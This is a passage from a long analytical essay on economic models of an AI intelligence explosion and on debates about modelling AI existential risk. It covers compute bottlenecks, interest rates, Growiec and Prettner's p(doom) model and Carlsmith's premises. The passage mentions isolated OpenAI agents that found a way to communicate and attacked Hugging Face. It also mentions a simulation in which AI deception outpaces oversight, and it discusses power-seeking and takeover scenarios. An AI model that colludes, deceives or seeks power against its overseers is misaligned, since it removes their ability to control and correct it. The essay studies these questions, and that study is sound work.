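Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips never changes. When software becomes twice as good, the company has the equivalent of twice as many researchers. If *r* is 0.5, total research has to quadruple for each doubling of quality, so each doubling takes four times as much new research as the last. The workforce has doubled, so the work takes twice as long. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only about 1.41 times as much new research as the last, so twice the workforce finishes it in about 71% of the time. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*)/2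 times as long as the one before.

If the first doubling takes a year, the next few take this many months:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| *r* = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *r* = 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 |

When *r* is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they never add up to more than 41 months, however many doublings there are. In the model, quality becomes infinite after 41 months. Real software has limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that runs at 50% of a chip's maximum efficiency and so can improve only twofold. We may therefore be able to use the model to predict whether progress will speed up at first, but not where it will stop.

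Good's "unquestionably" was too strong, because a machine that can do all the research won't cause an explosion if *r* is below 1. It could still cause a dangerous jump. A company that suddenly had ten times as many researchers would make several years' progress in the first year before diminishing returns slowed it down.

A model with one number also implies that enough weak researchers can replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip produces on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Progress speeds up only if the returns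 on both are above 1. If only efficiency improves, a growing number of AI researchers waits for people to finish the remaining tasks, and if only capability improves, the same number of AI researchers has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. With an *r* of 1.07 in the simple model, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before. But the 95% interval for efficiency runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a doubling might take more than twice as long as the last one or two-thirds as long. When Tadepalli simulated the whole range of uncertainty, an explosion occurred in 49% of runs, including 85% of the fifth where efficiency improved fastest and none of the fifth where it improved slowest.

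### Whether scarce chips would cap the process

Tadepalli's 49% figure doesn't account for the chips that researchers need for experiments, which is one of the main reasons to expect a slow takeoff. His model uses chips only to run the AI researchers themselves, but a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists often write research effort as

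*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

where *K* is computing power for experiments and *L* is the number of researchers, human or AI. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(*K* × *L*).) Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1, which makes *F* equal to 1. If *L* then rises to 100 while *K* stays the same, *F* rises to about 30 when σ is 2 and to 10 when σ is 1, but only to 1.98 when σ is 0.5. In that last case, even infinitely many researchers couldn't raise it above 2.

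In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) prove that when σ is below 1 and the number of chips is fixed, software can improve explosively only if each discovery makes later ones much easier. The effect would have to be so strong that even a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, they think an explosion is at least possible.

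Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had bought. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of computing, and companies respond by using about 25% more computing per employee, σ is roughly 2.5. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Their estimate was 2.58, so researchers seemed able to make up for a shortage of chips quite easily.

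A second version of the model produced the opposite result. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that researchers may need experiments close in size to the company's best models, which keep growing. If a company has ten times as much computing power for research but its largest model takes ten times as much to train, it can run no more full-size experiments than before. The estimate of σ in this version was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

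In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing and a shrinking share on staff. One version uses computing power, which had become much cheaper relative to wages, so companies seem to have been replacing people with it. The other uses full-size experiments, which had become more expensive relative to wages, so companies seem to have had to keep paying for them because people couldn't do the same job.

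We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing from only one company in one year. OpenAI reportedly spent a third as much on it that year as on training. They assumed the same ratio for every company and year, which fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took up 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, so even OpenAI's ratio is in doubt.

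Better researchers might also need fewer full-size experiments. If they can predict how a method will work at full scale from a test a thousandth of the size, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful tests. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is no better than people at making such predictions. But some improvements to algorithms help only in very large training runs, and even better researchers would need more chips to benefit from those.

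### How much AI is speeding up AI research

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether AI already helps its own developers enough for progress to sustain itself. They measured capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. Their condition is

1 × *x* × 6.5 > 1.

The 1 is their estimate of the return to research, close to Tadepalli's 1.07. The 6.5 is the number of index points a model gains when its software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient. The unknown, *x*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point. *x* has to be more than about 0.15, so a model that scores one point higher must make its developer's research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point more than Opus 4.7.

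Opus 4.8 was 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold.

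They concluded in September that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining itself but that the feedback was getting stronger. OpenAI had reported in July that the share of its research computing used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. An average over a year and a half can easily hide a recent rise like this, and developers have released stronger models since.

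AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The total computing power needed falls only to 50.5% of what it was. Progress would then come as a spurt that ends unless AI learns to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, such as how fast a program runs. AI may be slower to improve the design of the models themselves.

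Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of any developer's research budget is spent on running AI systems as researchers. The companies could narrow the uncertainty considerably by publishing these figures.

### Acemoglu's small number

Growth models can also make AI look harmless or unimportant. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first released in 2024, predicts that AI will raise American productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. The calculation relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which for small improvements gives

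productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect about 20% of work. He assumed that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of that within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. On those tasks, he expected AI to cut labour costs by 27%, which would cut total costs by about 14.4% because labour is only part of the cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the ten years. He thought this was probably too high, because AI would save less on tasks with no clear measure of success to learn from, and he lowered the figure to less than 0.53%. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports a larger predicted rise in GDP, of 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade, because companies would also invest more.

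The ten-year gain is easy to mistake for an annual one. An early version of the result was 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07% a year, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) had to explain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs the blog, would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible.

Acemoglu's multiplication is correct, but his inputs reflect the AI of the time. The 27% came from experiments with early chatbots in writing and customer support, and the 23% from a study of computer vision. If AI instead affected 40% of work and cut its cost by 40%, the same formula would give 16%, about 24 times his estimate. Hulten's theorem is only a rough guide to changes that large. The formula also leaves out what AI might discover, such as new drugs or better AI. *contra acemoglu on ai* notes that many other academic economists expect far larger effects, and Kulveit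 objects more broadly to what such models assume.

Official statistics so far look more like Acemoglu's forecast than like explosive growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve staff Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity still appears small, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect from AI on their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

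AI's most visible effect on GDP comes from building data centres. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that the construction boom has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Spending on data centres and their equipment is about 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but companies import most of the equipment. If a company buys a $10,000 server from Taiwan, investment rises by $10,000 and so do imports, which statisticians subtract, so American GDP doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out in the third quarter. The rise in share prices that came with the boom has also led people to spend more, and Furman estimates that this spending and the construction have together raised GDP by about 0.6%.

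Furman's percentages measure extra spending, most of which would disappear if the boom ended, while Acemoglu's are predictions of how much more people could produce with the same resources. Furman does see signs of a productivity gain, but calls them "debatable and not large". That is consistent with Acemoglu's forecast but only weakly supports it, because most of the ten years it covers are still to come and most companies use AI lightly or not at all.

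### What interest rates might reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their behaviour might be a better guide to the future than any one economist's model. In an essay in early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that financial markets were not expecting AI to transform the world soon. They used a standard equation for saving:

*i* = ρ + θ*g*.

Here *i* is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation, and *g* is the growth rate of the economy. The discount rate ρ measures how much less people care about the future than the present, partly because they may not live to see it, and θ measures how strongly they want steady spending over time. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest.

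The prospect of extinction has the same effect because nobody would be alive to spend their savings. If people believed there was a 5% chance of extinction each year, ρ would rise by about five percentage points and the interest rate from 3% to 8%. The argument therefore applies whether AI turns out well or badly.

At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year American government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded from this that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. Anyone who believed markets were wrong could borrow cheaply or bet on rates rising.

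Some evidence supports both parts of the equation. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) found that real interest rates rise when people expect faster growth. The evidence on extinction is indirect. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives, and people who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people faced a personal risk that doctors could measure. An investor who hears about AI risk may not believe it, or may keep saving for the case in which everyone survives.

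Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on rates depends on the kind of growth. If growth means more of the same goods, an extra dollar will be worth less once people have plenty, so they have less reason to save. If it means new goods, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, people have a reason to save for them, and rates could fall. Inequality could also weaken any rise in rates, because people who don't expect a share of the new wealth would keep saving. Chow and colleagues reply that interest rates depend mostly on wealthy people, who would expect to benefit.

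In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) finds that competition for AI's benefits could raise interest rates further. In his model, households that are richer when transformative AI arrives control more AI labour. Households accept a lower productive return on their assets in exchange for control of more AI labour later, and one-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

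*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined how bond markets reacted around 15 release dates of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around the releases and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Under the paper's model, a typical release made investors either expect slower growth or think that both extinction and extreme abundance were less likely. Researchers can't use bond prices to separate expectations of extinction from expectations of abundance, because bonds would be useless in either case.

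This is a strange reaction to evidence that AI was improving, and it doesn't hold for all models. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) repeated the study with 47 releases, about half of them open-weight models. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around the release of closed models and rose by about the same amount around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The size of the change was not clearly related to how good the model was or whether forecasters then expected AGI sooner. If yields reflected progress towards transformative AI, they should have moved more for better models. Investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI, or the release dates may have coincided with other news.

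Interest rates have probably become harder to interpret since then. In Furman's simulation, the data-centre boom raises rates because the Federal Reserve tries to stop the extra spending from causing inflation. Rates could therefore rise a little even if no investor expected explosive growth or extinction.

### Forecasts and results

Most forecasters who considered AI directly also underestimated its progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

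Todd includes his own forecast among those that underestimated AI progress. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most people expected, but AI reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

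Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI wouldn't have a large effect on GDP or employment by now. The models help explain why AI has done much more in mathematics than in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as writing code and improving algorithms, from the broader ones that most jobs need. AI only has to improve at the narrow ones to speed up its own development. A takeoff could therefore begin inside a few companies while the economy grew at its usual rate, and a government that waited for a jump in GDP might notice it very late.

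Even fast progress doesn't show that *r* is above 1. The feedback model holds the number of chips fixed, but the world's supply of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and the leading developers' staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. With that much extra input, AI could improve quickly even if it contributed nothing to its own development.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicts that when AI takes over AI research, there will be a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a single year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the takeoff would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expect growth in training compute and staff to slow, which should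 slow AI progress. If progress doesn't slow when those inputs do, the most likely reason will be AI's contribution to its own research.

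## The dispute over whether AI risk needs formal economic models

Economists can check a growth model against output, wages and interest rates. In 2023 Tyler Cowen complained that people who feared an AI catastrophe had given him nothing comparable to check. That April he answered a paper on natural selection and AI with a blog post whose title ended "Model this!", according to *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023). He wrote that he didn't understand why the author saw so much force in the paper.

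In May, Cowen repeated the complaint on the EconTalk podcast. He said he had asked well-informed people for a mathematical model of how the world was supposed to end, and that in some twenty years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done. Period. Flat out." He argued that with COVID and climate change, anyone can look at the models, decide whether to believe them and see them tested against data, while people worried about AI wrote very long essays. The episode description in his *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) adds that he found them too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain.

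Cowen was right that nobody had a testable model of the whole path to an AI catastrophe, but taken literally his claim was wrong, because models of single steps existed. Armstrong and colleagues had modelled a race to disaster ten years earlier. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had modelled an AI that strips a region of its resources, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had modelled an AI with an incomplete objective. Nobody had fitted any of these models to data about real AI systems.

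### Replies to Cowen

Many people in AI safety thought formal economic models would be a waste of time. They saw no need for equations to work out what happens if a very powerful machine has goals incompatible with human survival. They also suspected that a modeller with enough free choices could reach any conclusion. That is a good reason to distrust a model's result, but an essay writer has just as many free choices, and readers find them harder to spot.

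Others answered that models already existed, and listed forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive and how fast it would improve. One reader pointed out that these forecasts do not extend to AI killing people. In December 2022 the blogger Rohit Krishnan had estimated AI risk by adapting the Drake equation, which multiplies a string of factors to estimate the number of detectable alien civilisations. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI similarly multiplies probabilities. Another reader doubted that this method would satisfy an economist, who would want a model of the incentives of AI companies, regulators, thieves and the AIs themselves, and of what happens when they all act on those incentives.

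A more moderate reply was that equations suit only some of the steps. Epidemiologists could calculate how COVID would spread, but they needed other methods to judge how the public would respond. Nobody has a mathematical model of whether a government will decide to build nuclear weapons, so analysts use war games and expert judgement instead.

Some people objected to where Cowen placed the burden of proof. They pointed out that machine-learning researchers hadn't produced a model showing that the risk was low, and that drug companies have to show their products are safe before selling them. This is a reasonable argument about policy, but it doesn't help anyone estimate the risk.

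One person did send Cowen a simulation, in which AI systems became better aligned until their skill at deception overtook people's ability to oversee them, and then alignment fell sharply. By the sender's account, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence, which suggests that a model alone would not have been enough for him.

### An economy in which one consumer can kill the others

In 2024 an AI safety researcher responded to the challenge with a model from graduate textbooks. Several consumers each start with some quantity of every good and trade at market prices. Each always wants more of everything. One of them is a superintelligence, which can also kill all the others and take their goods before trading starts.

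Suppose the economy contains 100 loaves and 100 bottles of wine, and the AI starts with ten of each. It can exchange bread for wine, but it can't buy more than its own goods are worth. If it kills everyone, it has 100 of each. The general theorem is that there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and that no other equilibrium is better for it.

The result depends on the assumptions that killing is free and always works, and that people can offer only what they already own, because nobody in this economy produces anything. In the earlier comparison of trade with seizure, these assumptions set the cost of seizure to zero and leave out the gains from trade. The researcher admitted that adding the option to kill felt "almost like cheating", and one reader asked for a version in which people's work was worth something to the AI.

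The researcher wanted to make sceptics say which assumption they rejected. They might doubt that an AI could kill everyone, expect developers to give it a safer goal, or deny that language models maximize anything. Identifying the disputed assumption is useful because each disagreement needs different evidence to settle it, although the model can't supply that evidence.

A reply from 2023 did use data, of a sort. It estimated the chance that a misaligned AI would cause a catastrophe as

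1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6*g*)),

where *g* is the share of GDP that AI produces. The chance is 23% when the share is 30%, and 92% when the share is 90%. The model combines this with a measure of control, based on how well researchers can find trigger phrases that someone has deliberately hidden in a language model. The 3 and the 6 came from a small collection of historical slave revolts, which rarely succeeded unless enslaved people were a very large part of the population, as in Haiti. The model's author said the estimates were haphazard. Everything rests on the analogy between an economy that depends on AI and a society that depended on slavery, and the numbers make the analogy look firmer than it is.

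### How much risk a planner would accept

The most developed answer came from two economists. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, start with four probabilities: that AI able to do all valuable work arrives (*p*₁), that it takes over the main decisions (*p*₂), that its goals are misaligned (*p*₃), and that an AI with good goals at first can't correct them when circumstances change (*p*₄). Then

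*p*(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the chance of doom is 12.5% + 6.25%, or about 19%. With other inputs, Growiec and Prettner reproduce published estimates from below 0.01% to 95%. They present these inputs only as illustrations and decline to predict which are right.

Instead they ask how much risk a planner who cared about everyone's welfare would accept in return for faster growth. In their model, the utility of consuming *C* times the subsistence level is

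*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1)/(1 − θ),

where a higher θ means more aversion to risk. When θ is 1, this becomes the logarithm of *C*, which can rise forever. When θ is 1.5, it becomes 2 − 2/√*C*, which never reaches 2 however rich people get.

Suppose people consume 100 times subsistence, and developing AI will either raise that to 10,000 times or kill everyone, with extinction having a utility of 0. With θ at 1, success doubles utility from 4.6 to 9.2, so the planner would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction. With θ at 1.5, success raises utility only from 1.8 to 1.98, so the planner would accept at most a 9% chance.

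Growiec and Prettner's full calculation adds up utility over time, discounted at 3% a year. Consumption grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover and by 30% with one. The highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is then about 45% if θ, which measures risk aversion, is 1, and 0.28% if θ is 1.5. At 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty. They prefer values above 1, where most estimates of people's risk aversion lie, but call their results "extremely sensitive" to this choice. They also warn that people's attitude to ordinary financial risk may be a poor guide to how humanity should treat extinction.

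The published figures imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level, at which life has a value of zero in the model. This assumption is less visible but matters nearly as much. If the ratio were 100, with everything else unchanged, the limit for a θ of 1.5 would rise from 0.28% to about 6%.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Even with θ at 1, they find that people should be willing to give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds because, with 30% annual growth, the remaining eighth would exceed everything people consume today within seven years.

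This is a real economic model, but it doesn't answer Cowen's question. Growiec and Prettner assume that a misaligned AI causes immediate extinction, then work out how a society should act if it already believes there is such a risk. In their second model, from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a greater threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less inclined to invest in preventing it. The same impatience raises interest rates in Chow and colleagues' argument.

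### What a model of extinction would have to include

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson ask in *Extinction Risks from AI* whether anyone could write the model Cowen wanted. They consider the claim that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction, but take no position on whether it is true or whether any AI could pursue a goal that far.

They explain their method with an example. Alice has pointed a rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model in which the Moon stands still can't test Bob's argument, however precisely it describes the rocket. A crude model might be able to if it includes the Moon's motion and the rocket's travel time.

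The usual argument for extinction is that people can't specify exactly what they value, that an AI with a slightly wrong goal would take the world apart for resources, that people need that world to live, and that a powerful enough AI would get around any restriction. Kovarik and colleagues derive a condition from each step:

- Things people care about, such as happiness or being alive, can't be basic elements of the model. An AI with two buttons marked "help" and "harm" tells us nothing about how hard it is to define harm.
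- The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The AI must have at least one way around restrictions, such as acting through other people, copying itself, tampering with whatever restrains it, or doing something its designers didn't foresee.

The modeller must also have tried to describe the world accurately. For a model to prove anything, experts must be able to work out the AI's best strategy for each goal. The real world meets every condition except this last one. Simple models tend to meet the last condition but fail others. The textbook economy, for example, is easy to solve, but it includes killing everyone as a basic action, much like the button marked "harm".

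Each condition makes the model harder to solve. If the AI can dismantle anything, the modeller can't list its options in advance, and if it can persuade people to act for it, she must model people too. Kovarik and colleagues infer that a rigorous test may be infeasible, while an experiment would require building the dangerous AI. Existing scientific methods might then be unable to show whether the risk is real.

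They don't prove that a suitable model has to be complicated, and they accept that researchers could study parts of the problem separately. Their argument also concerns AI with unlimited power, so someone who wants to know what the next few generations of AI will do doesn't have to settle what happens in that case.

### Kulveit's criticism of economists

Cowen wanted people worried about AI to reason more like economists. In February 2026 Jan Kulveit argued that economists' own models of a world with AGI were mostly irrelevant or misleading. He wrote that an economist reduces an enormously complicated world to "something like 10 real numbers and a few differential equations". The mathematics is usually right, but it is hard to choose what to keep in the model, and economists have learned to make that choice by studying an economy run by people.

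Kulveit gives several examples of assumptions in standard economic models that could fail. The models assume that people do all the consuming and that companies make profits for human owners to spend, but an AI that owned property and had its own goals might spend money too. Economists also usually take people's preferences as given, but a much more capable AI might change them as easily as parents change a five-year-old's. Like Byrnes, Kulveit objects that the models separate capital from labour, when AI could be both. He adds that the models take secure property rights for granted.

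He has no objection to a narrow model that states its limits. His complaint is about economists who study one mechanism and then present the result as a forecast. Suppose a forecast depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right. The chance that all ten hold is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%.

The 0.6% figure is correct only if the assumptions are independent, which they probably aren't. For example, if people keep control of AI, they are also more likely to keep their property and remain the main consumers. If the first assumption has a 60% chance of holding and each of the others has a 95% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance that all ten hold is 38%. Kulveit notes that some papers combine assumptions that work against each other, which would push the figure below 0.6%. A forecast can also be right even if one of its assumptions is false, so 0.6% isn't the chance that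 the forecast is right.

One commenter sympathised but was disappointed that Kulveit hadn't shown a conclusion failing once an assumption changed. The commenter said that models predicting explosive growth, or a shrinking share of income for workers, didn't seem to depend on whether AIs consume things or influence people's tastes. Kulveit replied that a footnote named two examples, Acemoglu's forecast of small productivity gains and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*. He hadn't wanted to dissect individual papers, but he linked to critiques of both by the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. He gave Acemoglu's central assumptions about a one in a thousand chance of holding, and Trammell's about one in a hundred.

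The commenter had a point, because those odds are Kulveit's opinion and a reader needs to see which assumption changes which result. Kulveit shows this once, when he raises the copying objection to comparative advantage, but not for consumers or preferences.

Economists who want to drop the standard assumptions may also struggle to get published. Growiec, who agreed with most of the essay, commented that reviewers hate unfamiliar setups. He lists *The Economics of p(doom)* as published in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, but journals had rejected it at least seven times without sending it to reviewers. Cowen has said that the forecasters behind *AI 2027* should have submitted it to a journal. Peer review might well have improved their model, but an editor might not have sent it to reviewers.

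### Using models when there is little data

Rodrik claimed that models have the advantage of showing their assumptions, and Cowen was right to want that. Someone who writes that an AI would take our resources may not notice that they are assuming it can take them for free. In the textbook economy, that assumption is easy to find and change. Likewise, anyone who doubts Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% can put in a different θ and see how the result changes.

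His critics were right that a model wouldn't have changed how likely catastrophe was. In each model written to answer him, the modeller assumed the disputed step. The lack of a good model is also no reason to think AI is safe, because it leaves the size of the risk unknown, as the lack of models of delegation did in Hanson's dispute with Carlier and Davidson.

Formal models have been most useful in this debate when they predicted outcomes less extreme than the end of the world, because researchers could test those predictions. Gao and colleagues, for example, could use existing language models to look for the pattern that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implied. Epidemiologists could likewise compare a forecast of COVID infections with the cases hospitals reported a few weeks later. Within months, researchers could similarly test a model of how often the next generation of AI agents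 will cheat, or of how much oversight it would take to stop them.

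## How the case for AI risk was restated

By the time Cowen asked for a model in 2023, many people who worried about AI had stopped relying on the expected utility maximizer. They began to replace it around 2018, when Shah argued that coherence doesn't imply goals. Other critics soon asked whether advanced AI would be a single agent.

### Services instead of a single mind

The utility-maximizing agent began as an idealised model of human decision makers. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that people who used this model to describe a superintelligence were still imagining a kind of mind, however abstract. He suggested looking instead at the services AI systems provide to their users, such as translation and search.

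A translation system receives a text, produces a translation and stops. Superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry might improve its translations. But if developers train it for quality and efficiency, gaining extra resources or continuing to run after the task would not serve its goal. Drexler generalized this point using Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have a goal that lasts only a few seconds.

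One of the services could be developing new services. AI could then speed up AI research without any system rewriting itself in the way Omohundro had expected. Agents would exist too, but Drexler said in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2018 EA Global talk, that they "are not central, they are products". He saw little reason to build a general agent that modifies itself when a collection of services could do the same work. He didn't think this world would be safe, since people could use the services to commit crimes or to build dangerous agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo thought the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

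Drexler reviewed his forecast in 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He thought the services picture fitted the AI industry well, but he had expected many specialised systems, whereas a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Language models also made general agents easier to build than he had thought. A model that can imitate many kinds of people can imitate a dangerous one. He now expected companies to build general agents even though services made them less valuable.

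Drexler had also argued that designers could easily prevent AI systems from colluding by giving them different roles and no shared memory. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents that later attacked Hugging Face, but the agents found a way to communicate. This suggests that Drexler was too optimistic about how easy this would be, though it doesn't refute him, because he was describing systems carefully designed to check each other.

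### Stories that didn't match machine learning

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, observed in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018) that the published case for an AI catastrophe consisted mostly of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Yudkowsky's essays. Both relied on vague concepts and toy examples such as the paperclip maximizer, and Garfinkel couldn't see how to turn these into a realistic story.

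In the paperclip story, a factory owner receives a machine that is already superintelligent and then gives it a goal. In machine learning, developers start giving feedback when a system can do almost nothing, and it becomes capable as the feedback shapes its behaviour. Machines had also learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, although nobody can write down exactly how to do either. This weakens the story's implication that a machine will miss the nuances of human preferences because nobody can write them down.

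That is a good reply to the fear that AI won't understand what people want, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will understand and not care. Garfinkel didn't claim to have settled the matter, and he still thought AI safety was a more promising field than most, partly because so few people worked in it. But he warned about what he called justification drift. If a community stays equally worried while its reasons keep changing, it should check whether it is looking for reasons to support what it already believes.

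The arguments for AI risk were already changing. According to Tom Adamczewski's *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), Bostrom had argued in his book that catastrophe was likely if an AI had the wrong goals and its abilities jumped suddenly. The jump explained how one system could overpower everybody and why people couldn't fix their mistakes by trial and error. Christiano and Grace still worried about AI with the wrong goals but no longer assumed a sudden jump, while others worried about misuse or war between great powers instead. Adamczewski noted that people had generally made these newer arguments in less detail than the old one.

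### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith supplied much of the missing detail in a report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, deliberately avoided utility functions and tried to answer earlier objections, including those of Shah, Drexler and Garfinkel. In place of a maximizer he described a system with three properties:

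- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- Agentic planning: it uses a model of the world to make plans that further its objectives, and carries them out.
- Strategic awareness: its model is good enough to show what would happen if it gained or lost power over people.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plans but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board. A language model that writes a business plan on request is an agentic planner only if it chooses its outputs to further some objective. Carlsmith didn't require an agentic planner to plan all the time, to maximize expected utility, or to have objectives that are simple, long-term or constant.

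He then gave six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI with all three properties | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| AI that won't seek unintended power is much harder to build than AI that would but still looks worth using | 40% |
| Some AI in use seeks power and does enormous damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% |
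| The problem grows until almost everyone has lost power to AI for good | 40% |
| That outcome destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The list makes disagreement easier to locate than the paperclip story did. Someone who gives the third premise a probability of 20%, for example, halves the total without disputing anything else. But Carlsmith's looser requirements make it harder to predict what the system will do. A maximizer takes any option that is slightly better by its own standards, whereas a planner with several objectives may have a reason to seek power and decide against it. Carlsmith listed confusion about concepts such as agentic planning among the most likely ways his argument could mislead.

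In February 2025 Carlsmith wrote that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. Like Gallow, he now stressed that power can be useful to an AI without being worth pursuing given everything else the AI cares about.

He compares the AI to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. Suppose the money is worth 100 units to her, she dislikes stealing enough to subtract 30 whether or not she succeeds, getting caught would cost her 60, and keeping her job honestly is worth 20. If her chance of success is *p*, stealing is worth

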